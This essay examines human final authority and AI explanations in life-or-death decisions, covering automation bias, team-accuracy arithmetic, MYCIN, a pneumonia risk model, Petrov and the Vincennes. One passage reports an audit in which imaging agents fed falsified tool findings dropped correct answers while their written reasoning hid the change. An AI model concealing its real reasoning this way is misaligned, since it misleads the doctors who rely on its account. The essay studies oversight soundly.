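# Explanations and human final authority in life-or-death decisions made with AI advice

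## Who decides, who advises, and what an explanation is for

Doctors, soldiers and rescue workers often make life-or-death decisions with advice from software. A program may propose a drug, rank possible targets or warn of an approaching aircraft. A person then makes the decision that takes effect, a power called *final authority*. The World Health Organization treats human final authority as a principle for medicine, saying that "the final decision should remain with humans" (quoted in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026). Many people who work on explainable AI also hold that the person can decide responsibly only if the system supplies an *explanation*, meaning information about why it gave its advice that helps the person decide whether to accept it.

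In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient has a blood clot in his lung. The hospital's software recommends a full dose of a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys, and it lists its reasons: the clot on the scan, the patient's weight, and normal kidney function. The doctor has two minutes before she must go to another emergency. The software used a kidney result that is three days old. A newer one, on a different screen, shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, so a full dose will build up in his blood and he may bleed to death. The doctor has the final say and an accurate explanation of how the software reached its advice, but she also needs the newer result to know that the dose is dangerous.

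### Approving an action, stopping it, or having no part in it

The hospital's program is a *decision support system*, software that recommends, ranks or warns but leaves the decision to a person. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) write that such systems are typically used for decisions that require some human judgment, even though people broadly agree on the method.

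Other arrangements leave the person less to do. Military writers usually describe them in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decision and action. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on robotic weapons, describes a human as "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on a human command. The human is "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human input.

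Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate this in terms of causes. When approval is required, nothing happens until the person acts, whereas under a veto the process continues unless the person stops it. The difference is large for the doctor, although one influential scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring steps. Suppose the other emergency calls her away before she has read the screen. If the software orders the drug unless she objects, the patient gets the overdose. If the drug needs her approval, he goes without treatment until she returns, which is also dangerous with a clot in the lung.

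These labels have limits. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues against the whole vocabulary and points out that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for controlling its speed. DiNapoli also objects that the labels don't set a minimum for how much the person must contribute. Human Rights Watch had met the same problem in 2012, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was very limited. In Baum and Laux's civilian example, someone who must click "approve" for every decision but judges none of them is in the loop without overseeing anything. This is why people call for *meaningful human control*, mainly of weapons, which requires a person to understand and govern a use of force and not merely approve it.

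### When an explanation is critical

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that whether the person needs an explanation depends on how the person and the machine share the work. They sort explanations as not helpful, beneficial or critical. An explanation does not help an operator who steers a robot by remote control, since the robot decides nothing. It also doesn't help much where the machine has full control and its reasons are obvious, or where a bad result would do little harm. It is beneficial where it does some good, such as building trust, but the system would perform just as well without it, and critical where the task depends on it.

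Rosenfeld and Richardson put medical diagnosis and search and rescue in the critical class because a person is "ultimately" tasked with the final decision there. That person has to choose whether to accept the machine's suggestion, and may also have to judge whether it is safe for the patient or for someone awaiting rescue. On this view, she has no basis for choosing without the machine's reasons.

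This is an argument from the person's role, and Rosenfeld and Richardson do not test it. They also describe a case that doesn't fit it well. They allow that a diagnostic system might work at peak efficiency as a black box, whose inner workings nobody can follow, and that its users might rely on it because of its exemplary record. Explanations would then mostly serve researchers who want to learn about the disease. So one hospital could own two diagnostic systems, one in each class, with a doctor holding final authority over both. The difference would be whether the doctor means to judge each piece of advice or to rely on the system's average performance. An exemplary record is a good reason to rely on the average, but it doesn't show her which of today's patients the system is wrong about.

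### Faithful explanation and justification

If she does mean to judge each case, much depends on what kind of explanation she gets. Rosenfeld and Richardson write *L* for the algorithm that produces the advice and *I* for the interpretation of it that the user sees. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that the logic in *I* resembles the logic in *L*. A *justification* is an argument that the advice is right, and it doesn't require any connection between *I* and *L*. A small decision tree can serve as its own faithful explanation, since anyone can trace the branches. The logic of a deep neural network can't be traced this way, so designers attach a separate tool, commonly one that highlights the part of an image that most influenced the result. Rosenfeld and Richardson rate such pictures low on faithfulness, because a bright patch over a shadow on a lung shows which area influenced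 the network but not why it classified the shadow as a tumour.

Justifications have honest uses. Rosenfeld and Richardson mention software that persuades people to eat healthier food, and user acceptance is a sensible measure of success for a film recommender. But justifications are a problem when the reader's job includes refusing advice, because they are meant to win acceptance and can be just as fluent when the advice is wrong. If the hospital's software had told the doctor that guidelines support full-dose treatment for a clot in the lung, the statement would have been true and authoritative but useless to her, because it wouldn't have directed her to the kidneys. "Normal kidney function", which the software actually relied on, at least gives her something to look up. Faithful explanations can also expose a bad method behind good results. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe text classifiers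 that scored well by relying on a document's heading and ignoring its content.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites work by Schmitt and colleagues on spotting disinformation, in which free-text explanations could make non-experts more accurate but also induced blind trust when the AI was wrong. An explanation that looks like a record of the system's reasoning may also leave out the step that mattered. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports a pilot audit of AI agents that read medical images using other software tools. The auditors planted false findings in the tools' output. Agents abandoned answers they had already got right, and their written reasoning did not disclose the change, so a doctor reading it would have seen a coherent argument for the wrong diagnosis.

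Even a faithful explanation does not solve the whole problem. In the invented case, the explanation was faithful, but the dose was still wrong because the data were faulty. A more detailed explanation also takes more time, and the doctor has two minutes. Rosenfeld and Richardson make this point about online stock trading, where a fuller explanation gives the user more confidence but may use up the time available to act.

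### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable system also tend to stop checking for problems themselves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence (a commission error) or to miss problems the system does not flag (an omission error). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers found both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks well before modern AI, and that evidence of automation bias now extends to AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

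Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both forms in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The system gave correct alerts for some patients and no alerts for others. For the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false alert about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference with one click. The experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should follow the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

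| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug | Withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct alerts had a large benefit, so the experiment is not a case against alerts. But the students did far worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts. They had little experience of prescribing, and no real patient was at risk, so the percentages probably do not carry over to a working ward. The students had been warned and given the means to check, so their errors cannot be blamed on the lack of either.

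Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants opened all the information they needed to check the advice and still followed it when it was wrong, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Better software may not prevent these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more of them with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that its effect depends on the task.

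### What an independent check needs

Lyell and colleagues recommend verification as the remedy. The useful kind is an *independent check*, which tests the advice against evidence that did not come from the system that gave it. The newer kidney result and the students' drug reference are both evidence of this kind. Rereading the software's reasons, however carefully, is not an independent check.

A person's judgment can also gradually lose its independence from the AI. Baum and Laux ask whether someone could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by other means. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and knows the patient's history could, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through a computer-generated overlay could not. Their hardest example is an intensive-care doctor who can override an early-warning system but has learned from long use of it what a patient in danger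 looks like. She can disagree with any given alert but may still share the system's blind spots.

Besides evidence, the doctor needs the skill to read a kidney result and know what it means for this drug, the time to find that result, and the power to refuse the recommendation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar but more general list, in which an overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Intentions matter because someone unwilling to make the effort will not catch much, even if she meets the other requirements. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include time and resources among the things an organisation has to provide. In their example, a hospital using software that looks for bleeding on head scans has to allocate time for people to review the software's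 findings. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. A doctor who must sign every order but has no time to examine any of them is in that position.

### Counting what the person adds

Simple arithmetic shows whether an explanation helped a person catch errors or only made her agree more often. Suppose she first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides. Let *B* be the share of cases that both get right, *A* the share that only the AI gets right, and *H* the share that only the person gets right. In the remaining cases, both are wrong.

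Two rates describe how she treats the advice. *Uptake of right advice*, *u*, is how often she switches to the AI's correct answer when she would have been wrong alone. *Resistance to wrong advice*, *r*, is how often she keeps her own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Some papers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and researchers have measured both in physicians advised by language models. Automation bias of the commission kind is 1 − *r*. Then:

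**Team accuracy = B + A·u + H·r**

The formula assumes that people always keep an answer they share with the AI, so they lose none of *B* and correct none of the cases where both are wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this assumption Agreement. The paper's counts from seven clinical datasets show that the assumption is a fair approximation, with exceptions. In five of the seven, clinicians abandoned a shared answer about 2 percent of the time or less. The figure was 5 percent in a study of bowel endoscopy and 14 percent in a small study of spinal X-rays.

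In 100 invented cases, the person alone would get 70 right and the AI alone 80. At first, she takes up right advice at a rate *u* of 0.6 and resists wrong advice at a rate *r* of 0.6. Then the designers add a persuasive explanation, which raises *u* to 0.9 and lowers *r* to 0.2.

| Who is right before the advice | Cases | Right in the end, u = 0.6, r = 0.6 | Right in the end, u = 0.9, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
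| Both (*B*) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI (*A*) | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the person (*H*) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Team total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

The explanation raised the team's score by two points, and anyone who saw only the totals would call it a success. But the person now catches 2 of the AI's errors, down from 6. The score now matches the AI's because the team's decisions have become more like the AI's.

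To find out when the team does better than the AI alone, set the two scores against each other. The AI alone gets *B + A*. The team wins if *B + A·u + H·r > B + A*, and taking *B* and *A·u* from both sides leaves:

**H·r > A·(1 − u)**

Before the explanation, the person caught 6 of the AI's errors and rejected 8 of its correct answers. Afterwards, she caught 2 errors and rejected 2 correct answers.

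The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right in 90 cases, with *A* at 25 and *H* at 5, even a person who never gave up a correct answer would have to accept more than four-fifths of the right advice for the team to outperform the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate and people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the team to outperform either one alone. In their clinical data, the team did so in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who fell short of it mostly by overruling it when it was right. They kept a right answer against wrong advice roughly 85 to 91 percent of the time, but switched to right advice only 16 to 41 percent of the time. Campagner and colleagues speak of a "dominance trap" in these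 datasets, in which a strong AI weakens people's readiness to correct it, but their counts suggest a pattern close to the opposite of automation bias. The clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them hold on to it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the invented one. The experiment tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of trials. From the first condition to the last, the share of people's final answers that were correct rose from about 62 to 67 percent. The share of trials in which they rightly overrode the AI went from 10.9 to 8.9 percent, a change too small for the experiment to establish. These results are almost exactly what we would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

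The overall rate of agreement cannot replace *u* and *r*. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they may be right in every case or in only a third, depending on which advice they refuse.

Team accuracy has its own weakness, since it counts every mistake equally. In the invented example, the explanation reduced the cases where the person rejected correct advice from 8 to 2, but increased the cases where she abandoned her own correct answer from 4 to 8. If the first kind of mistake delays a treatment and the second kind kills, the explanation does more harm than good, even though accuracy rises by two points. Whether she should keep final authority when the AI alone would score higher is partly a moral question that no value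 of *u* or *r* can settle.

The formula also takes *H* as given, which is safe only if the person forms her judgment before she sees any advice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how earlier help can do harm that is hard to detect. For example, an explanation might shape the person's first judgment so that she and the AI both get 66 cases right instead of 60, and she alone gets 4 right instead of 10. The AI errors she could catch have then fallen from 10 to 4, but measuring only her accuracy would not reveal the change, because it is still 70, and the AI's is still 80.

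## MYCIN and a pneumonia risk model that could show their reasoning

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program worked from partial evidence. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's developers recall assuming that physicians would not take advice from a program they could not question, so they added commands that displayed its reasoning. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules MYCIN had used.

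### Rules and certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules written with specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives this example: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

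The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), where 0 means there is no information or the evidence cancels out (University of Texas at Austin, *Certainty Factor Meaning*). MYCIN multiplied a rule's factor by its certainty that the rule's conditions held. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, it combined them as *x + y(1 − x)*, so each new piece of evidence moved the total part of the remaining way to 1.

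MYCIN's developers concluded that a certainty factor mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. A doctor who read 0.75 as a probability of three in four would therefore have misunderstood the explanation, even though it was faithful. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's theoretical and practical limits and proposed an alternative based on probability theory.

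MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could settle the goal and tried to find out whether their conditions held, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor. It asked each question to check a condition of a particular rule, and it could display that rule on request.

### A consultation about meningitis

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. His doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. A stained sample of his spinal fluid showed no organisms. The program's thirty-fifth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY instead of answering.

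MYCIN displayed rule 545. The program had already established five of the rule's conditions: the infection was meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the cause was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, there would be evidence for several organisms, including *E. coli* at 0.75.

The user then typed HOW and the number of the condition about a bacterial cause. MYCIN listed seven rules with a figure beside each. The first three figures were 0.19, 0.51 and 0.95, and the last was 0.98. When the user asked how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, MYCIN cited the age the user had typed in reply to question 2.

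The user confirmed that the infection came from the hospital. Rule 545 then supported *E. coli* at 0.75 × 0.98, or about 0.74. A second rule, which used the patient's low white blood cell count, added evidence of the same strength:

**0.74 + 0.74 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.93**

MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, to cover *E. coli* and three other organisms.

A doctor could have used this display to catch some errors. If she knew that the man had had brain surgery, she would have seen that a condition in rule 545 was false. But the figures in the HOW list were easy to misread. The typescript's annotation describes them as the strength of the evidence from each rule, when they are running totals. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) prints the second rule on the list, which concerns protein in the spinal fluid. For this patient's protein level, that rule supports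 a bacterial cause at only 0.4. Combined with the 0.19 from the first rule, that gives 0.51.

The explanations also couldn't correct a user's wrong answers. Before recommending a dose, MYCIN asked whether the patient's kidneys might be impaired, and the user typed no. A doctor relying on a three-day-old kidney result could have typed no by mistake, and the program would have traced its advice back to that answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it.

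MYCIN also could not explain why a rule was true. Clancey's example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained only the rule. A doctor treating a child with a deadly infection and few other drug options would need the reason to know what she would risk by breaking the rule.

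### The 1979 evaluation

The developers first tested MYCIN's advice on blood infections, in two studies where the expert judges knew they were rating a computer. Approval was about 75 percent in both. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, the judges in the first study seemed to apply different, perhaps stricter, standards than they would have applied to a human consultant, and nobody knew what score a human expert would get.

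Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten meningitis cases that were hard to diagnose. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them or that one came from a program.

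| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, but its lead over the best specialist, 52 to 50, means little with only ten cases. The judges also disagreed. In one case, four chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. MYCIN seems to have prescribed about as well as the specialists and much better than the student.

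The study tested only the program's prescriptions. No doctor in it received MYCIN's advice, asked WHY, and then decided, so it did not measure how often doctors followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

### Why doctors never used it routinely

The developers never ran that experiment on the wards either. *Major Lessons from This Work* puts a typical consultation at 50 or 60 questions, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* estimates that one could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy. Doctors would have had to find a terminal and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and its knowledge was soon out of date as new drugs appeared.

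Physicians the team surveyed in 1980 rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program. The survey is evidence of what doctors wanted, but the developers acknowledged that they could not prove explanations made a difference without a trial in a clinic. MYCIN was not unusual in going unused. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987, reported that few programs, if any, were actively advising physicians.

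Electronic records have since removed much of the typing, and most models now learn patterns from data instead of using rules from specialists. Learning from data created a new problem, because a model can learn a rule that no specialist would have written.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

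Another team member's method produced readable rules from the same kind of data, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in these patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) later wrote that the doctors thought this was probably what had happened, and added that people with asthma may also seek help sooner.

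The pattern in the data was real, and an insurer predicting deaths under existing care would want to keep it. But a hospital using the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma alive. Testing the model's accuracy on the project's data would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. The doctors recognised it because they could check the model against their independent knowledge of asthma and hospital practice.

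The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They used a *generalized additive model with pairwise interactions*, which adds up separate contributions:

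**log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …**

Each *f* is a curve, or a heat map for a pair of features, that a person can inspect. The model had 56 of these terms. One showed the asthma pattern again, and an expert could delete it or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data instead. A model trained without it could presumably pick up the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

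The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s rules had not revealed the chest pain pattern. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned it too, which would mean the team's caution was justified.

### What the model displays for one patient

Caruana and colleagues show individual patients only for a second model, which predicts whether someone will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, far too many to read, so the display ranks them by how much they raise that patient's risk and shows the top six. One cancer patient had a predicted risk of 93 percent, against an average of about 9 percent. The six terms all concerned drugs the patient had received:

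| Drug | Contribution to log-odds | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Prednisone (steroid) | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| Etoposide (cancer drug) | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| Mesna (given with chemotherapy) | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| Doxorubicin (cancer drug) | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Dexamethasone (steroid) | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| Ondansetron (for nausea) | 0.18 | 1.20 |

A doctor could infer that this patient was having aggressive chemotherapy and that the cancer might not be responding, but she should not conclude that stopping the steroids would keep the patient out of hospital, because the model records associations, not causes. The list is also incomplete, since these six terms bring the prediction from the average risk to only about 31 percent. Thousands of terms that are not displayed account for the rest.

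Suppose a hospital had used the same kind of display for pneumonia, with the asthma error still in the model. For a patient with asthma, the display would have first listed the terms that raised the risk. In the model, asthma lowered the risk, so it would have ranked near the bottom and probably not appeared among the top six. The doctor would then have seen a low overall risk and six accurate reasons, but not the asthma term that made the risk too low.

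The people who found the error were in a much better position because they were examining the whole model before it affected any patient, and they could take a strange rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. MYCIN's explanations were meant for a physician in the middle of a case, but their best-documented use was also by its makers. Clancey (2019) recalls that the team used them every day to refine the program. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider basic reasoning traces, the earliest kind of explanation, better suited to debugging than to other uses.

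### Readable models or explanations added afterwards

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for models like the pneumonia one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to training an unreadable model and then adding a tool to explain it. A perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary, while one that matches the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also argues that readable models usually perform about as well as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists.

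One reply is that readability costs accuracy. Caruana and colleagues themselves write that there is often such a trade-off, and the 1990s team accepted one. In their own results, however, it had almost disappeared:

| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
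| Readable model with interactions | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Small differences in AUC are a poor reason to prefer a black box for predicting pneumonia risk, because correcting a model that wrongly treats asthma as protective would probably lower its AUC.

The other reply is that people misread readable models, and the 2015 paper supports it. Caruana and colleagues write that the cancer patient's six terms together triple the odds of readmission, but their own figures give a factor of about 4.7. For another patient, they describe a term labelled "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" as a benign tumour. If the people who built the model can make these mistakes, so can a doctor with two minutes to read it. I think this is a reason for several people to examine a model before it is used, which they can do only if it is readable.

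How much of this applies to today's large neural networks depends on the task. Rudin's advice still holds for a risk score calculated from a table of named measurements. For scans and free-text notes, there is often no readable model that performs about as well, because a single pixel has no medical meaning and a graph of its effect would be useless. Her criticism of added explanations still applies to these networks, including language models, whose stated reasons may not match the computation behind their answers. Researchers can find some of a large network's internal features and change them to alter its behaviour, but they can't show everything it has learned, as Caruana and colleagues could with 56 graphs.

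Developers who can't read a model's reasoning can still test it by changing one fact about a patient and comparing the predictions. The 1990s team could have found the asthma pattern in their neural network this way. With 46 features, they could have tested every feature and all 1,035 pairs. Free-text notes have no fixed list of features to test, so testers mostly find the dangerous patterns they already thought to look for.

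## Air-defence crews and computer warnings: Petrov, the Vincennes and Patriot

The researchers who found the asthma error could discuss it with doctors at their next meeting, but air-defence crews have minutes, sometimes only one, to decide whether a computer's warning is right. They may shoot down an airliner or one of their own side's aircraft if they fire at a false target, and people on the ground may die if they fail to stop a real missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, recounts how a software timing error in 1991 kept an American Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers.

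### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States. He later recalled sitting for a few seconds in front of a red screen that read "launch", according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). The system then reported four more launches. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, describes the screen changing to "missile strike" while the system reported its highest level of confidence.

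An attack was conceivable that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) add in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that NATO was preparing an exercise centred on tactical nuclear weapons, which worried Soviet leaders.

Petrov telephoned the ground radar operators and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Shipler (2022) reports that he put the odds of being right at 50-50. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the warning.

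Petrov's reasons for doubt were not equally strong. The best known is that the system reported only five missiles. As Shipler recounts, Petrov told a journalist that nobody would start a war with so few. The count came from the system he doubted, but he knew independently how the United States was likely to attack. He checked the warning against that knowledge, as the doctors checked the pneumonia model against what they knew about asthma. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* offers some support for his reasoning, since it judges the system able to detect a massive attack but unreliable for individual launches. Still, he knew only what the Americans would probably do, and he could have been wrong.

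Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. He had worked on its software and knew it well, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. This was a reason to doubt every alarm, including a true one, so it was little help in judging this one. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov* gives a more specific reason for doubt: the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification too quickly. Only someone who knew the software would have noticed this, but the evidence still came from the system itself.

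The ground radar was the only fully independent check. It used different sensors and would have shown real missiles once they rose above the horizon. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, that would have happened some minutes after the satellites' warning, so an empty radar screen was weak evidence against an attack at first and stronger evidence as time passed. Engineers later corrected the fault by cross-checking the satellites' reports against those of another satellite in a different orbit.

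Petrov did not have final authority over a launch, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. His role was to advise the people who would decide, and he advised them well. The alarm went automatically to his superiors, and there were at least three levels of command between him and any decision to act. Soviet plans at the time also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before launching.

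Petrov is one remembered success, and his case cannot show how often people correct such systems. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes one of the other false alarms, in November 1979, when American missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs after a warning of a massive Soviet strike. Nobody launched then either. No real attack has ever tested these operators, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have had a perfect record. Nobody knows whether Petrov, or anyone else in his position, would have accepted a correct warning.

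### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, detected the airliner almost at once. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

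The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the Aegis recordings with what the crew believed and reported:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian-type signal only | Military signal linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
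| Route | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre | Leaving its route to attack |

The machine's data were correct, but the crew made several errors. The two most important, about the transponder and the altitude, arose in different ways.

A transponder replies to radio queries from *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. Flight 655 sent only Mode III replies. Early in its flight, however, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14s had used. The reply, which was never repeated, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his query equipment did not follow it automatically and kept monitoring the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day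 also carried signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the captain's large display.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the ship's tactical information coordinator began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. He repeated this at every opportunity, although his own readout should have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the reports by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed them on as fact. He explained afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them." He trusted his colleagues over the machine, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense.

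Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large display couldn't show an aircraft's current altitude. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The first report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Rogers's adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited for a while because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

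USS *Sides*, another American ship about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft with its own radar. Members of the crew saw the aircraft climbing and took it for a regular flight that sailors called a Haj (pilgrimage) flight. The captain judged it no threat to his ship. The inquiry's published timeline shows no message passing these judgments to Rogers.

### Stress, expectation and a poor display

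The US Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help the inquiry explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. During the gunboat fight, one of the *Vincennes*'s guns jammed. The ship turned so sharply to use the other that books and equipment fell onto the control-room floor.

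The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once the coordinator believed he was watching an F-14, he appears to have interpreted what he saw to fit the attack he expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also considered the simpler explanation that he read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and he or his listeners mistook it for altitude.

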